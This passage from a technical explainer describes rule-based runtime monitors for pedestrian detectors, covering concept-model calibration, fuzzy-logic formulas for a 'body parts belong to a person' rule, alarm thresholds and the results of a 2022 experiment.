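where m is the usual weighted sum and v is how much that sum varies between the plausible sets of weights. If m is 2, the ordinary score is 0.88. With a v of 8, it falls to 0.73. Where the plausible weights disagree, the score moves towards 0.5.

Schwalbe and colleagues could use the full version of the method, which records how all the weights vary together, because a concept model has only 257 parameters and needs a table of about 66,000 numbers. Such a table for a whole detector, with its millions of weights, would take far too much memory. The correction lowered the MCE of Dice from 0.62 to 0.45 and that of balanced cross-entropy from 0.88 to 0.77, but that of plain cross-entropy only from 0.146 to 0.140. The alarms also improved only slightly, and the choice of loss mattered much more than the correction. It applied only to the concept models, so the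 detectors' person scores kept their calibration errors, an ECE of 0.044 for Mask R-CNN and 0.071 for EfficientDet D1.

### Why calibration does not travel

Calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Schwalbe and colleagues both trained and tested on MS COCO photographs, so their figures do not show how well calibrated the scores are at night, in rain or with a different camera. Even a change in how common limbs are is enough to make the scores miscalibrated. Among pixels with a calibrated score of 0.8, four show an arm for every one that does not. If arms become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 0.4 to 1, and only about 29% of the pixels with that score show an arm.

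Such a change is likely between the study's training images and images from the road. Every image used to train the arm model contained an arm, but many frames from a car's camera contain no people. The scores would be too high on the road, and the monitor would raise more false alarms than expected from its calibration.

The Laplace approximation offers some protection, since the plausible weights often give different predictions for unfamiliar activations, which moves the score towards 0.5. It does not help if unfamiliar objects produce familiar activations, for example if a mannequin's arm produces the same activations as a human arm. Engineers therefore have to measure calibration again on data from the conditions in which the monitor will run, separately for day and night, and on frames both with and without people.

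### Describing concepts in words

Labelling is the most laborious part of building concept models, and a vision-language model such as CLIP can replace much of it. CLIP was trained on captioned images to convert pictures and texts into vectors, with a picture and a fitting caption close together. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used CLIP to interpret the activations of another network, a ResNet18 that assigns one of ten labels, such as "truck" or "deer", to a whole image. Because this network only classifies whole images, the study does not test bounding boxes or missed objects.

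The team trained a linear map that converts the classifier's 512 activations for an image into an approximation of CLIP's 512-number vector for the same image. They represented a concept such as "wheels" by averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention wheels, then measured how close the converted image was to each concept. Because closeness has no natural threshold, they compared concepts in pairs, for example whether an image is closer to "metallic" than to "ears". With 18 concepts, this gave 324 comparisons. For each class, they recorded which comparisons usually hold when the classifier is right and which usually hold when it is wrong. At runtime, their monitor flags an image if its comparisons look more like those recorded for wrong classifications.

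Hu and colleagues state in their introduction that the monitor detects errors with about 80% accuracy, but their detailed results for ordinary misclassifications are much weaker. Overall, the monitor caught 16.3% of these errors and wrongly flagged 4.9% of correct outputs. The classifier was wrong on 163 of 5,000 test images, or 3.3%. At that rate, 1,000 images would produce about 5 correct alarms and 47 false ones, a precision of roughly 10%. The recall for individual classes ranged from 50% to 100%, which cannot average to 16.3%, so the overall figure must come from a different calculation. The class figures are also based on very few cases, since only a quarter of the 163 errors were left for testing. The monitor did better on images that the team had manipulated to fool the classifier. It caught 63% of a mixture of such attacks and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean images.

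In the same study, CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 misclassified images when it received the images themselves. When Hu and colleagues instead gave it the classifier's converted activations, CLIP still chose the right class for 84 of those 145, which suggests that the activations held the right information and the error arose in the classifier's last layer. For the other 61, the activations themselves seemed to be wrong. A concept model attached to a detector can only help with errors of the first sort, where the activations encode the arm but the detector does not report the person. The split is a rough estimate, because the method sometimes attributed errors to the wrong part of the classifier when the team introduced them deliberately.

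At runtime the monitor needs only the linear map, since running CLIP would take too much computation. However, the map inherits CLIP's weaknesses, and CLIP's accuracy dropped to 14.8% when the team changed the brightness of the images. The method also describes an image as a whole, while the body-part rule depends on where the arm is. To use the method with a detector, engineers would have to train and test a new map for single boxes or locations.

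### Whether a concept vector matches its name

The weights of a concept model form a vector, which researchers usually name after the concept in its training labels. The name is justified only if the vector responds to that concept. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, identifies two assumptions behind this practice, that a linear boundary can separate the activations of different concepts and that the activations of one concept are similar enough for a single vector to capture them. The second assumption may hold less well for arms, which can be bare, sleeved or seen end-on. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, review alternatives such as clusters, regions and curved boundaries, which fit varied concepts better but are harder to interpret. They add that nearly all methods for locating concepts assume that an activation belongs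 to a fixed place in the image, an assumption that does not hold for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

A concept model can perform well by responding to something other than its concept. Engineers are less likely to notice this than a concept missing from the activations, which makes the model perform badly. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated the problem with 148 kinds of object and a ResNet50 image classifier. They trained linear models to decide whether an image contains, say, a horse. They then collected images without horses that the model had wrongly accepted and trained a second model with these as its "horse" examples. On average the second models, trained without any images of the object they were named after, were right in 74% of cases, compared with 81% for the normal models and 50% for guessing. Both kinds of model must have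 relied heavily on things that tend to accompany the object. The model for "car", for example, responded to vegetation and stretches of road.

The team then pasted the objects onto random backgrounds. The accuracy of the normal models fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. The models most similar to the concept models in a rule monitor were those trained on masks, with the same weights at every location. Their accuracy started lower, at 73%, but fell only to 61%, the best result on random backgrounds. Training on masks evidently helps, but much of the problem remains. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that such models tend to rely more on textures, such as the shiny metal of a car, than on more distinctive features, such as its wheels.

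Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues tested *Net2Vec* masks in a similar way on seven networks, including two object detectors. They pasted cut-out objects onto ten kinds of background and compared the IoU on each with the average over arbitrary backgrounds. Machine rooms caused the largest losses, up to 38% for boats. Road scenes lowered the IoU for many concepts, including cars (7%) and street signs (almost 10%), although both are common on roads. The IoU for persons was fairly stable, changing by between −7% and +3%. Some of this bias comes from the concept model's training images, and engineers can reduce it by varying the backgrounds in those images. The rest comes from the detector's own activations, so retraining the concept model cannot remove it.

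Neither study tested body parts, which usually appear with the rest of the body. An arm model could therefore do well on ordinary photographs by responding to nearby shoulders and torsos. It would then fail for the woman behind the truck, whose torso is hidden, and the body-part rule exists for cases like hers. A concept classifier that runs independently of the detector could learn the same shortcut. Engineers can check for it by covering the torsos in test images and measuring how far the values on the remaining limbs fall.

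## Computing how far an output breaks a rule

Once the concept models have produced their masks, the monitor has several scores for every pixel, one for each body part and one for the persons the detector has reported. It then combines them into a single truth value for the rule. Engineers can choose from several formulas for this, and the same scores can raise an alarm under one formula but not another.

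### From a sentence to a formula

The body-part rule, "heads and limbs belong to a person", is the formula F(p) = IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p). Schwalbe and colleagues build its two halves from simpler predicates:

IsBodyPart(p) = IsEye(p) ∨ IsArm(p) ∨ IsWrist(p) ∨ IsLeg(p) ∨ IsAnkle(p)

IsPartOfAPerson(p) = ∃q: IsPerson(q) ∧ CloseBy(p, q)

The sign ∨ means "or", and ∃q means "there is a pixel q such that". A pixel therefore counts as part of a person if a nearby pixel lies on a person the detector reported.

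To evaluate such a formula, a program parses it into a tree, replaces each logical sign with an arithmetic operation, and calculates from the leaves upwards, as the survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes. For the body-part rule, the leaves are the scores from the concept models and the detector, and the result at the root is the truth value.

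### Four sets of operations

In Boolean logic, every statement is true or false, and each operation, such as "and", has one fixed meaning. For truth values between 0 (false) and 1 (true), logicians have proposed several sets of operations, all of which agree with Boolean logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product versions are enough to build every continuous fuzzy "and". Schwalbe and colleagues consider these three, along with a Boolean baseline that first turns every score into true or false at a threshold t, normally 0.5.

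| Operation | Boolean | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a | 1 if a < t, else 0 | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a and b | 1 if both reach t, else 0 | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) | a · b |
| a or b | 1 if either reaches t, else 0 | min(1, a + b) | max(a, b) | a + b − a · b |
| If a then b, as "not a, or b" | 1 if a < t or b ≥ t, else 0 | min(1, 1 − a + b) | max(1 − a, b) | 1 − a + a · b |
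| If a then b, residuated | as in the row above | as in the row above | 1 if a ≤ b, else b | 1 if a ≤ b, else b / a |

The table has two rows for "if a then b" because fuzzy logic has two common ways to define it. In Boolean logic, "if a then b" means the same as "not a, or b", so one definition builds it from the "not" and "or" of the chosen logic.

### One pixel by hand

Suppose the arm mask has a value of 0.8 at a pixel and the other four body-part masks are 0 there. A person box with a score of 0.3 covers the pixel. With the "not a, or b" definition, the Łukasiewicz truth value is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. The Gödel value is the larger of 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.3. The product value is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. In Boolean logic, the arm counts as present and the person as absent, so the rule is false.

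| Logic | Truth value | Alarm score | General formula for the alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | 0.5 | max(0, a − b) |
| Gödel | 0.3 | 0.7 | min(a, 1 − b) |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.56 | a · (1 − b) |
| Boolean | 0 | 1 | 1 if a ≥ t and b < t, else 0 |

For any pair of scores, Łukasiewicz logic gives the lowest alarm score of the three fuzzy logics and Gödel logic gives the highest, though they can tie. An alarm threshold chosen for one logic is therefore wrong for another. At a threshold of 0.6, this pixel would raise an alarm in Gödel logic but not in the other two fuzzy logics. The logics can also rank pixels differently. A second pixel with an arm value of 0.6 and no person box has an alarm score of 0.6 in all three, which is higher than the first pixel's score in Łukasiewicz and product logic but lower in Gödel logic.

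Boolean logic discards the size of the conflict. It treats an arm score a of 0.51 with a person score b of 0.49 as a full breach, although the Łukasiewicz alarm score is only 0.02. Gödel logic, whose alarm score is the smaller of a and 1 − b, keeps more information. An alarm threshold of 0.5 removes that information, because the Gödel score reaches 0.5 at the same pixels where Boolean logic finds a breach, apart from exact ties.

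The choice of "or" matters when several body-part masks contain noise. Suppose all five masks have a value of 0.2 on a patch of wet road with no person box. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds these values up to 1, so the monitor reports a full breach. The product version gives 1 − 0.8⁵ (about 0.67), and the Gödel version gives 0.2.

### Why residuated implication misfires

The second definition of "if a then b", residuated implication, is the largest value z for which "a and z" is no truer than b. In product logic, it is the largest z with a · z ≤ b, which is b / a, capped at 1. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, trace it to the intuition that "if a then b" is fully true exactly when b is at least as true as a.

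Residuated implication seems to suit the body-part rule. If the arm and the person both score 0.5, the detector's output is as certain as the concept model's, so there is little reason for suspicion. In this case it gives a truth value of 1, while "not a, or b" gives only 0.75 in product logic and 0.5 in Gödel logic.

The product version of residuated implication handles small values poorly, and small values cover most of an image. On bare asphalt, the arm mask might have a value of 0.02 and the person map 0.01. Nothing there suggests an arm, but the implication's truth value is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. A pixel with an arm value of 0.9 and a person value of 0.45 gets the same result, because only the ratio of the two values matters. "Not a, or b" separates the two cases, giving about 0.98 for the asphalt and about 0.51 for the arm.

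Gödel logic does even worse on the asphalt, with a residuated truth value of 0.01. Its truth value can also change abruptly. With a person score of 0.30, it drops from 1 to 0.30 when the arm value rises from 0.30 to 0.31. Łukasiewicz logic avoids both problems because its two definitions coincide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is the only logic of this family in which all operations are continuous.

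The person map makes the problem worse. Its value is exactly 0 outside every person box, while the body-part values come from a sigmoid, which practically never outputs exactly 0. Even a tiny arm value on an empty road therefore gives a truth value of 0 under product logic (0 divided by a positive number), which is a full breach. Schwalbe and colleagues tried to suppress this by setting all body-part values below 0.005 to 0. Residuated implication still caused many false alarms, so they used "not a, or b" for their main experiments.

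### "For all" and "there exists"

A pixel's truth value shows whether the rule holds at one point. To judge a whole image, the monitor has to evaluate a statement such as "every pixel satisfies the rule". In standard fuzzy logic, "for all" takes the lowest truth value among the cases and "there exists" takes the highest. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) explains the intuition that a general claim is only as true as its least true case.

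Another option is to join the truth values of all the pixels with the "and" of the chosen logic. In Gödel logic this again gives the minimum. In the other two logics this fails on images because tiny shortfalls add up. An image of 400 by 400 pixels, the size used for Mask R-CNN in the 2022 study, has 160,000 truth values. If each is 0.999, their product is about 10⁻⁷⁰ and the Łukasiewicz "and" gives exactly 0, so an almost perfect image scores as a total breach. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, also warn that computers round the product of so many small numbers to 0 because they cannot represent it.

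The mean is less sensitive to exceptions than the minimum. *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (2017) uses a mean for "for all" so that a single tailless cat does not refute the rule that cats have tails. This suits judging a rule or a whole dataset, but an alarm has to respond to the exception. Suppose the forearm of the woman behind the truck covers 1,200 of the 160,000 pixels, and the rule has a truth value of 0.1 at each of those 1,200 pixels and 1 everywhere else. The minimum is 0.1, but the mean is 0.993.

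Even with few cases, the product and the mean can differ widely. Van Krieken and colleagues work through a scene with two objects and the rule that the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. The rule applies to four ordered pairs of objects, one with a truth value of about 0.62 and the others above 0.99. The product is 0.612, close to the minimum, while the mean would be about 0.90.

Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the truth values of the body-part rule over all test images for each of two detectors. The averages fell between 0.975 and 0.994, depending on the logic, and Mask R-CNN always scored higher. Such averages can rank two detectors, but they are too close to 1 to show which image contains a problem.

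Engineers who use the mean also have to be careful with two equivalences from Boolean logic:

- "There exists" normally means the same as "it is not true that for all … not". If "for all" is a mean, this definition turns "there exists" into the same mean, so the two statements always have the same truth value. A few high values then count for almost nothing. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore use the maximum for "there exists".
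- "Every pixel in this box satisfies the rule" normally means the same as "for every pixel in the image, if it is in the box, it satisfies the rule". Suppose the box covers 1% of the image and every pixel in it breaks the rule completely. The mean over the box is 0. The mean over the image is 0.99, because the other 99% of pixels satisfy the "if" statement trivially.

There are compromises between mean and minimum. The generalised mean error for truth values x₁ to xₙ is

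1 − ((1/n) · Σ (1 − xᵢ)^k)^(1/k)

With k = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as k grows it approaches the minimum. For the woman's forearm it gives 0.993 with k = 1, 0.92 with k = 2 and 0.45 with k = 10. Systems that train networks with logical rules often use it. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which describes one such framework, analyses it in detail, and *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses it for rules about business processes such as loan applications.

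Advice from this training literature does not always apply to monitors. Van Krieken and colleagues criticise the minimum because training with it would adjust only one case at a time, and that case might be a legitimate exception, such as a black raven covered in red paint. A monitor does no training and can use the minimum, because its purpose is to find the case that fits the rule worst.

### Turning boxes into masks

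The body-part masks have a value for every pixel, but the detector outputs boxes. To convert the boxes to masks, Schwalbe and colleagues set every pixel inside a person box to the box's score and every pixel outside it to 0. Where boxes overlap, they combine the scores with the "or" of the chosen logic. For experiments that need a map of where people actually are, the same procedure works with hand-drawn boxes and a score of 1.

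The result also depends on how "or" is defined. Detectors sometimes draw two boxes around one person. If their scores are 0.4 and 0.5, the combined person value is 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.7 in product logic and 0.9 in Łukasiewicz logic. In the last two, the second box counts as additional evidence, even though both boxes may come from nearly the same activations. The higher values also make a breach at that place harder to find.

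A box only roughly outlines a person. Its corners usually contain background, so if a missed pedestrian's arm lies in the corner of someone else's box, the rule holds and the monitor raises no alarm.

The monitor must also bring all the maps to the same resolution. Enlarging the coarse concept masks keeps the detail of the person boxes but makes the limbs too wide. The monitor can instead shrink the larger maps by max pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its highest value. This preserves the peaks, but the alarm then shows only which block a problem is in.

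The predicate CloseBy(p, q) can prevent breaches where enlarged limbs spill over the edge of a correct person box, by counting a pixel as part of a person if it lies just outside the box. Its simplest version is 1 if q lies within a small window around p, and 0 otherwise. A smoother version decreases with the distance d between the two pixels:

CloseBy(p, q) = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

The constant σ controls how quickly closeness decreases with distance. Schwalbe and colleagues wanted a closeness of 0.8 at 4 pixels and ignored everything beyond 12 pixels. They report a σ of about 2.77, but this formula gives 0.8 at 4 pixels only when σ is about 6.

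Suppose an arm mask has a value of 0.8 at a pixel that lies 4 pixels outside a person box with a score of 0.9. Without CloseBy, the person value at that pixel is 0 and the alarm score is 0.8. With CloseBy and product logic, the nearest pixel in the box contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Since this is the highest value nearby, it becomes the truth value of IsPartOfAPerson, and the alarm score falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.72), or about 0.22. The drawback is that the arm of a missed child standing right beside a detected adult would get the same low score.

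The smooth version also needs a lot of memory. The monitor can restrict its search to a window around each pixel, since pixels further away contribute nothing. But with windows of 25 by 25 pixels, a straightforward implementation for a 400 by 400 image still holds 100 million values at once, or about 400 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. The simple version needs much less, because when "there exists" is computed as a maximum, it amounts to max pooling of the person map. In preliminary tests, both versions gave better results than no tolerance, and the smooth version helped more. Schwalbe and colleagues nevertheless left out the tolerance in their main experiments, so that a pixel counted as close only to itself, and handled the noise in a later step.

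### Pixel, region and detection monitors

The same truth values can feed monitors that report at different levels of detail. The pixel monitor is simply the map of alarm scores:

M(p) = 1 − F(p)

Because each alarm has an exact position, the planning software can stop relying on one part of the image and keep using the rest, or ignore alarms far from the car's path. The map highlights only the body parts on the list, so it may show a missed pedestrian's arm and leg but never the torso. The map is also noisy, so a later program has to determine whether a few scattered pixels matter.

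A region monitor gives one score for a whole image or for a part of it, such as the lane ahead. Its simple form takes the highest alarm score in the region R:

M_simple(R) = max of M(p) over all p in R

One faulty pixel is then enough for an alarm. The smoothed form first replaces each alarm score with the average over a square window around it, an operation called average pooling, and takes the maximum afterwards:

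M_smooth(R) = max of AveragePool(M)(p) over all p in R

In logical terms, this is the truth value of "there is a pixel whose neighbours all breach the rule", taking the maximum for "there exists" and the mean for "for all". The mean is less of a problem here than over a whole image because the window is small. Schwalbe and colleagues used windows of 33 by 33 pixels, about as tall as a typical head in their test images.

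A window of that size contains 1,089 pixels, so a single noisy pixel with an alarm score of 0.9 contributes less than 0.001 to the average. If the forearm of the woman behind the truck is 20 pixels wide and 60 long, it fills 660 pixels of the best-placed window, which gives a smoothed score of 660 × 0.9 / 1,089, or about 0.55. If she stood twice as far away, her forearm would be 10 pixels wide and 30 long, and the score would fall to 0.25. Average pooling with a fixed window thus suppresses small breaches whether they come from noise or from distant people. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothing ignores the size of objects.

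The third monitor judges each person box as a whole and uses the person-has-parts rule. For box i, the formula is

(∃p: IsPersonᵢ(p)) → (∃p: IsPersonᵢ(p) ∧ IsBodyPart(p))

where IsPersonᵢ(p) is the score of box i if p lies inside it and 0 otherwise. In the street scene, the coat has a person box with a score of 0.7. Suppose the highest body-part value inside it is 0.1. In Łukasiewicz logic, the second half of the formula is max(0, 0.7 + 0.1 − 1) = 0, so the alarm score is 0.7. For a real person with the same box score and a body-part value of 0.9, the second half is 0.6 and the alarm score only 0.1. Product logic separates the two cases less clearly, with alarm scores of 0.65 and 0.26. Even a perfectly visible limb would leave an alarm score of 0.21, because in product logic "not a, or b" is not fully true when both halves have the same intermediate value.

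This monitor identifies the suspicious box but not a location inside it, because the evidence is that something is missing. Once the masks are computed, it only has to take one maximum per box. A single high body-part value anywhere in the box satisfies the rule, so noise that causes false alarms in the simple region monitor makes this one miss errors.

### The whole procedure

In the pseudocode below, AND and OR stand for the operations of the chosen logic, and max stands for "there exists".

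```
boxes, activations = detector(image)

person = map of zeros
for each person box with score s:
    inside the box: person = OR(person, s)

part = map of zeros
for each concept model:
    part = OR(part, enlarge(concept_model(activations)))

near  = person                  # optionally widened with CloseBy
truth = OR(1 - part, near)      # body-part rule at every pixel
alarm = 1 - truth

mark every pixel where alarm >= pixel threshold
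warn about the image if max(average_pool(alarm, 33)) >= region threshold

for each person box with score s:
    shown = max over the box of AND(s, part)
    flag the box if 1 - OR(1 - s, shown) >= box threshold
```

Nearly every line applies one simple operation to a whole map, which graphics processors do quickly. Current software for fuzzy rules has the same structure. *sLTN* (2026), for example, applies "and", "or" and "not" to each element of an array separately and uses quantifiers to collapse the array along one or more axes. The maps could also have an axis for video frames, although rules about the order of events need their own operators.

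### What the number means

An alarm score of 0.56 is a degree of truth, not a 56% chance that the detector has missed someone. A degree of truth applies to a vague statement, such as "Petr is tall", which can be partly true even when his height is known. *Fuzzy logic and probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 2013) distinguishes this from probability, which is a degree of belief in a statement that is either true or false.

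Except at blurred edges, a pixel either shows an arm or does not, so a score of 0.8 for "this pixel shows an arm" expresses uncertainty about which is true. "These two pixels are close" is vague, so CloseBy returns a degree of truth. The body-part rule multiplies or compares the two values as if they were the same kind of number. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes much of the use of fuzzy logic with neural networks as relatively naive because it treats fuzzy logic as a continuous version of Boolean logic. The paper describes probabilistic logic as a more natural fit for uncertainty.

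The distinction matters in practice because a fuzzy logic computes the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts alone, and probabilities don't combine that way. Suppose that 0.8 and 0.3 are perfectly calibrated probabilities, so the pixel shows an arm with a probability of 80% and no person with a probability of 70%. The probability of "an arm and no person" can then be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how the two statements are related. It is at least 50% because the two probabilities add up to 150%, and at most 70% because it can't exceed the probability of no person. If the two statements are independent, it is 56%.

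These three numbers are the alarm scores of the pixel in the worked example. The Łukasiewicz score is the smallest possible probability, the Gödel score is the largest, and the product score is the probability if the statements are independent. An engineer who chooses a logic therefore also assumes how the statements depend on each other, usually without having measured it. Independence is unlikely here because the concept models and the detector use the same activations.

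The assumption is also the same for every pair of concepts, although pairs are related in different ways. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) compares the three versions of "or" on a traffic-light formula and finds that they behave differently. No single version fits every pair of body parts. In the labels that Schwalbe and colleagues used, a wrist is part of an arm, so if both masks have a value of 0.6 at a pixel, the probability that the pixel shows either should be about 0.6, as in Gödel logic. A pixel can't show both an eye and an ankle, so the probability that it shows either should be the sum of the two values, as in Łukasiewicz logic.

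Probabilistic logic would treat each pair correctly if it were given the dependencies between the concepts, but separately trained concept models do not output them. The computation also grows quickly because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially as statements are added, as *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* points out. Six true-or-false statements about one pixel have 64 combinations, and the same statements about two neighbouring pixels have 4,096.

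Hájek and colleagues offer a consistent way to use fuzzy logic with probabilities. They treat the probability of a statement as the degree of truth of a second, vague statement: that the first is probable. An arm score of 0.8 then means that "it is probable that this pixel shows an arm" is true to degree 0.8. The monitor in effect checks the rule "if an arm is probable here, a person is probable here". This rule is about the scores, so it makes sense to compute its truth value from them alone.

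Under this reading, the Łukasiewicz alarm score measures how far two probabilities conflict. If every arm belongs to a person, a pixel cannot be more likely to show an arm than to show part of a person. So scores of 0.8 for arm and 0.3 for person cannot both be right, and the alarm score is their difference, 0.5. Hájek and colleagues show in one of their proofs that the Łukasiewicz truth value of an implication, computed from probabilities, is never lower than the implication's probability. For calibrated scores, the alarm score is therefore a lower limit on the probability of an arm without a person, however the two depend on each other. With several body parts, the limit still holds if the monitor combines their masks by taking the maximum, which is a second kind of "or" in Łukasiewicz logic. It can fail if the monitor adds the masks, because the sum may exceed the true probability that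 any part is present.

A betting game that Robin Giles devised in 1974, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the same number. One player bets a dollar that the pixel shows an arm, and the defender of the rule must then bet a dollar that it shows a person. Each pays the other a dollar if their bet fails. The first player expects to pay 20 cents and the defender 70 cents, so the defender loses 50 cents on average, which matches the alarm score of 0.5.

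Engineers can also use the alarm score to sort outputs by how suspicious they are, without treating it as a probability. The score is a reasonable measure for this because, in all three fuzzy logics, it never falls when the arm value rises or the person score drops. It takes little compute, and it worked slightly better than Boolean logic in the tests by Schwalbe and colleagues. Engineers still need labelled images to find out how often a given score coincides with a real error.

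## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring what breaches reveal

Engineers who test a monitor on labelled images first decide what counts as an error, then choose a threshold on one set of images and measure the alarms on another.

### What counts as an error

A breach of the body-part rule should reveal a missed person, so testing the rule requires an exact definition of "missed". Schwalbe and colleagues counted a pixel as missed if it lay inside a hand-drawn person box and the detector's person score there was no higher than 0.5. They then slid a window of 33 by 33 pixels over each image and counted the image as faulty if missed pixels filled at least half of the window (about 545 pixels) at any position.

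This definition doesn't always match whether the detector missed someone. If the detector finds a person but draws a much too small box, the uncovered area can make the image faulty. If it misses a distant person whose box measures 20 by 25 pixels, the image counts as correct, because 500 pixels cannot fill half of the window. A missed person also goes uncounted if a neighbour's box covers the same pixels. Zimmermann and colleagues used a stricter definition for their learned monitor, in which a single person without a well-fitting box makes the image unsafe, however small they appear.

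The width of the window largely determines the base rate. Schwalbe and colleagues calculated it for several widths on the same 2,693 photographs:

| Width of the window in pixels | Share of images that count as faulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% |
| 9 | 70.3% |
| 17 | 49.1% |
| 33 | 27.7% |

With a window of one pixel, almost every image counts as faulty, because a detector's box rarely matches the hand-drawn one exactly. When Schwalbe and colleagues widened the window in the error definition, the monitor's precision fell because fewer images counted as faulty. Engineers should therefore fix the definition before they see any results and base it on the hazard, for example on how large a pedestrian appears at the distance at which the car must start braking.

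### Choosing a threshold

Engineers need three sets of labelled images: one to train the concept models, a validation set to choose the threshold, and a test set to measure the result. All frames from one drive belong in the same set, because nearly identical frames in two sets would make the test too easy. On the validation set, a script records each image's alarm score and whether the image is faulty, then tries different thresholds. A lower threshold can only add alarms, so it raises recall but also produces more false alarms.

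One way to choose the threshold is to fix the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free images that raise an alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues set aside 10% of their 64,115 training photographs and chose the threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on those. They then applied it unchanged to their test images and to six other collections, which included sketches, paintings and photographs taken in bad weather. Such a threshold can be found by sorting the validation scores. With 2,000 error-free validation images, it is the score that 100 of them exceed. The false-alarm rate will then probably lie between 4% and 6% on new images of the same kind, but it can be far from 5% on images of a different kind.

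Another way is to maximise an F-score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number between 0 and 1:

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

F1 weights precision and recall equally. F10 depends almost entirely on recall, and F0.1 almost entirely on precision. For a monitor with 50% precision and 90% recall, F1 is 0.64, F10 is 0.89 and F0.1 is 0.50.

After choosing the threshold, engineers run the unchanged monitor on the test set and report precision, recall and the base rate, ideally with the raw counts. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor judges correctly, is a poor substitute. Ferreira and colleagues warn that it misleads when errors are rare. If 0.03% of boxes are wrong, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.97% accurate.

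Researchers often also report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen error-free one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Computing the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but the result doesn't account for how common errors are. Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead when errors are much rarer or much more common than correct cases.

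### The 2022 experiment

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the body-part rule on val2017, the MS COCO validation set, which contains photographs of everyday scenes, few of them taken from a car. Zimmermann and colleagues also count 2,693 images when they restrict val2017 to images with people, so every photograph in the 2022 test presumably showed at least one person. If so, the test did not measure false alarms on empty roads.

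The test covered two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third the size. A script padded each photograph to a square and scaled it to 400 by 400 pixels for Mask R-CNN and 640 by 640 for EfficientDet D1. The 33-pixel window spans 8% of the image's width for Mask R-CNN and 5% for EfficientDet D1. A missed person must therefore be 1.6 times as tall in the original photograph to make the image faulty for Mask R-CNN as for EfficientDet D1, so the two detectors' results are not directly comparable.

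The AUC for single pixels was 0.829 to 0.834 for Mask R-CNN and 0.840 to 0.847 for EfficientDet D1, depending on the logic. The results were weaker for whole images, with the smoothed region monitor. "Calibrated" in the table means that the concept models used the Laplace approximation.

| Detector and logic | AUC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 | Best F0.1 | Best F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Boolean | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 | 0.421 | 0.975 |
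| Mask R-CNN, Boolean, calibrated | 0.620 | 0.144 | 0.458 | 0.423 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz | 0.632 | 0.282 | 0.462 | 0.484 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, product | 0.632 | 0.244 | 0.466 | 0.467 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, product, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.465 | 0.470 | 0.975 |
| EfficientDet D1, Boolean | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 | 0.899 | 0.993 |
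| EfficientDet D1, Boolean, calibrated | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.749 | 0.895 | 0.993 |
| EfficientDet D1, Łukasiewicz | 0.690 | 0.557 | 0.752 | 0.895 | 0.993 |
| EfficientDet D1, Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 | 0.899 | 0.993 |
| EfficientDet D1, product | 0.689 | 0.500 | 0.751 | 0.897 | 0.993 |
| EfficientDet D1, product, calibrated | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 | 0.896 | 0.993 |

The AUC is probably higher for pixels than for images because most pixels are easy. On sky or a wall, all the body-part masks are close to 0, and so is the alarm score. An image's score is its highest smoothed value, so a faulty image ranks above a correct one only if its breach scores higher than the worst false alarm in the correct one. A high AUC for pixels does not mean a high recall, because the rule cannot highlight torsos or the corners of boxes, both of which the error definition counts as missed.

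For EfficientDet D1, Schwalbe and colleagues also read two points off the precision-recall curve. One threshold gave recall of at least 98% with precision of at least 60%, and another gave precision of at least 95% with recall of at least 10%.

They chose the thresholds for the "best" scores using the test images. This probably inflated the scores only slightly, since they tuned a single number on thousands of images, but a threshold chosen on a separate validation set could not have scored higher.

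### Comparison with a constant alarm

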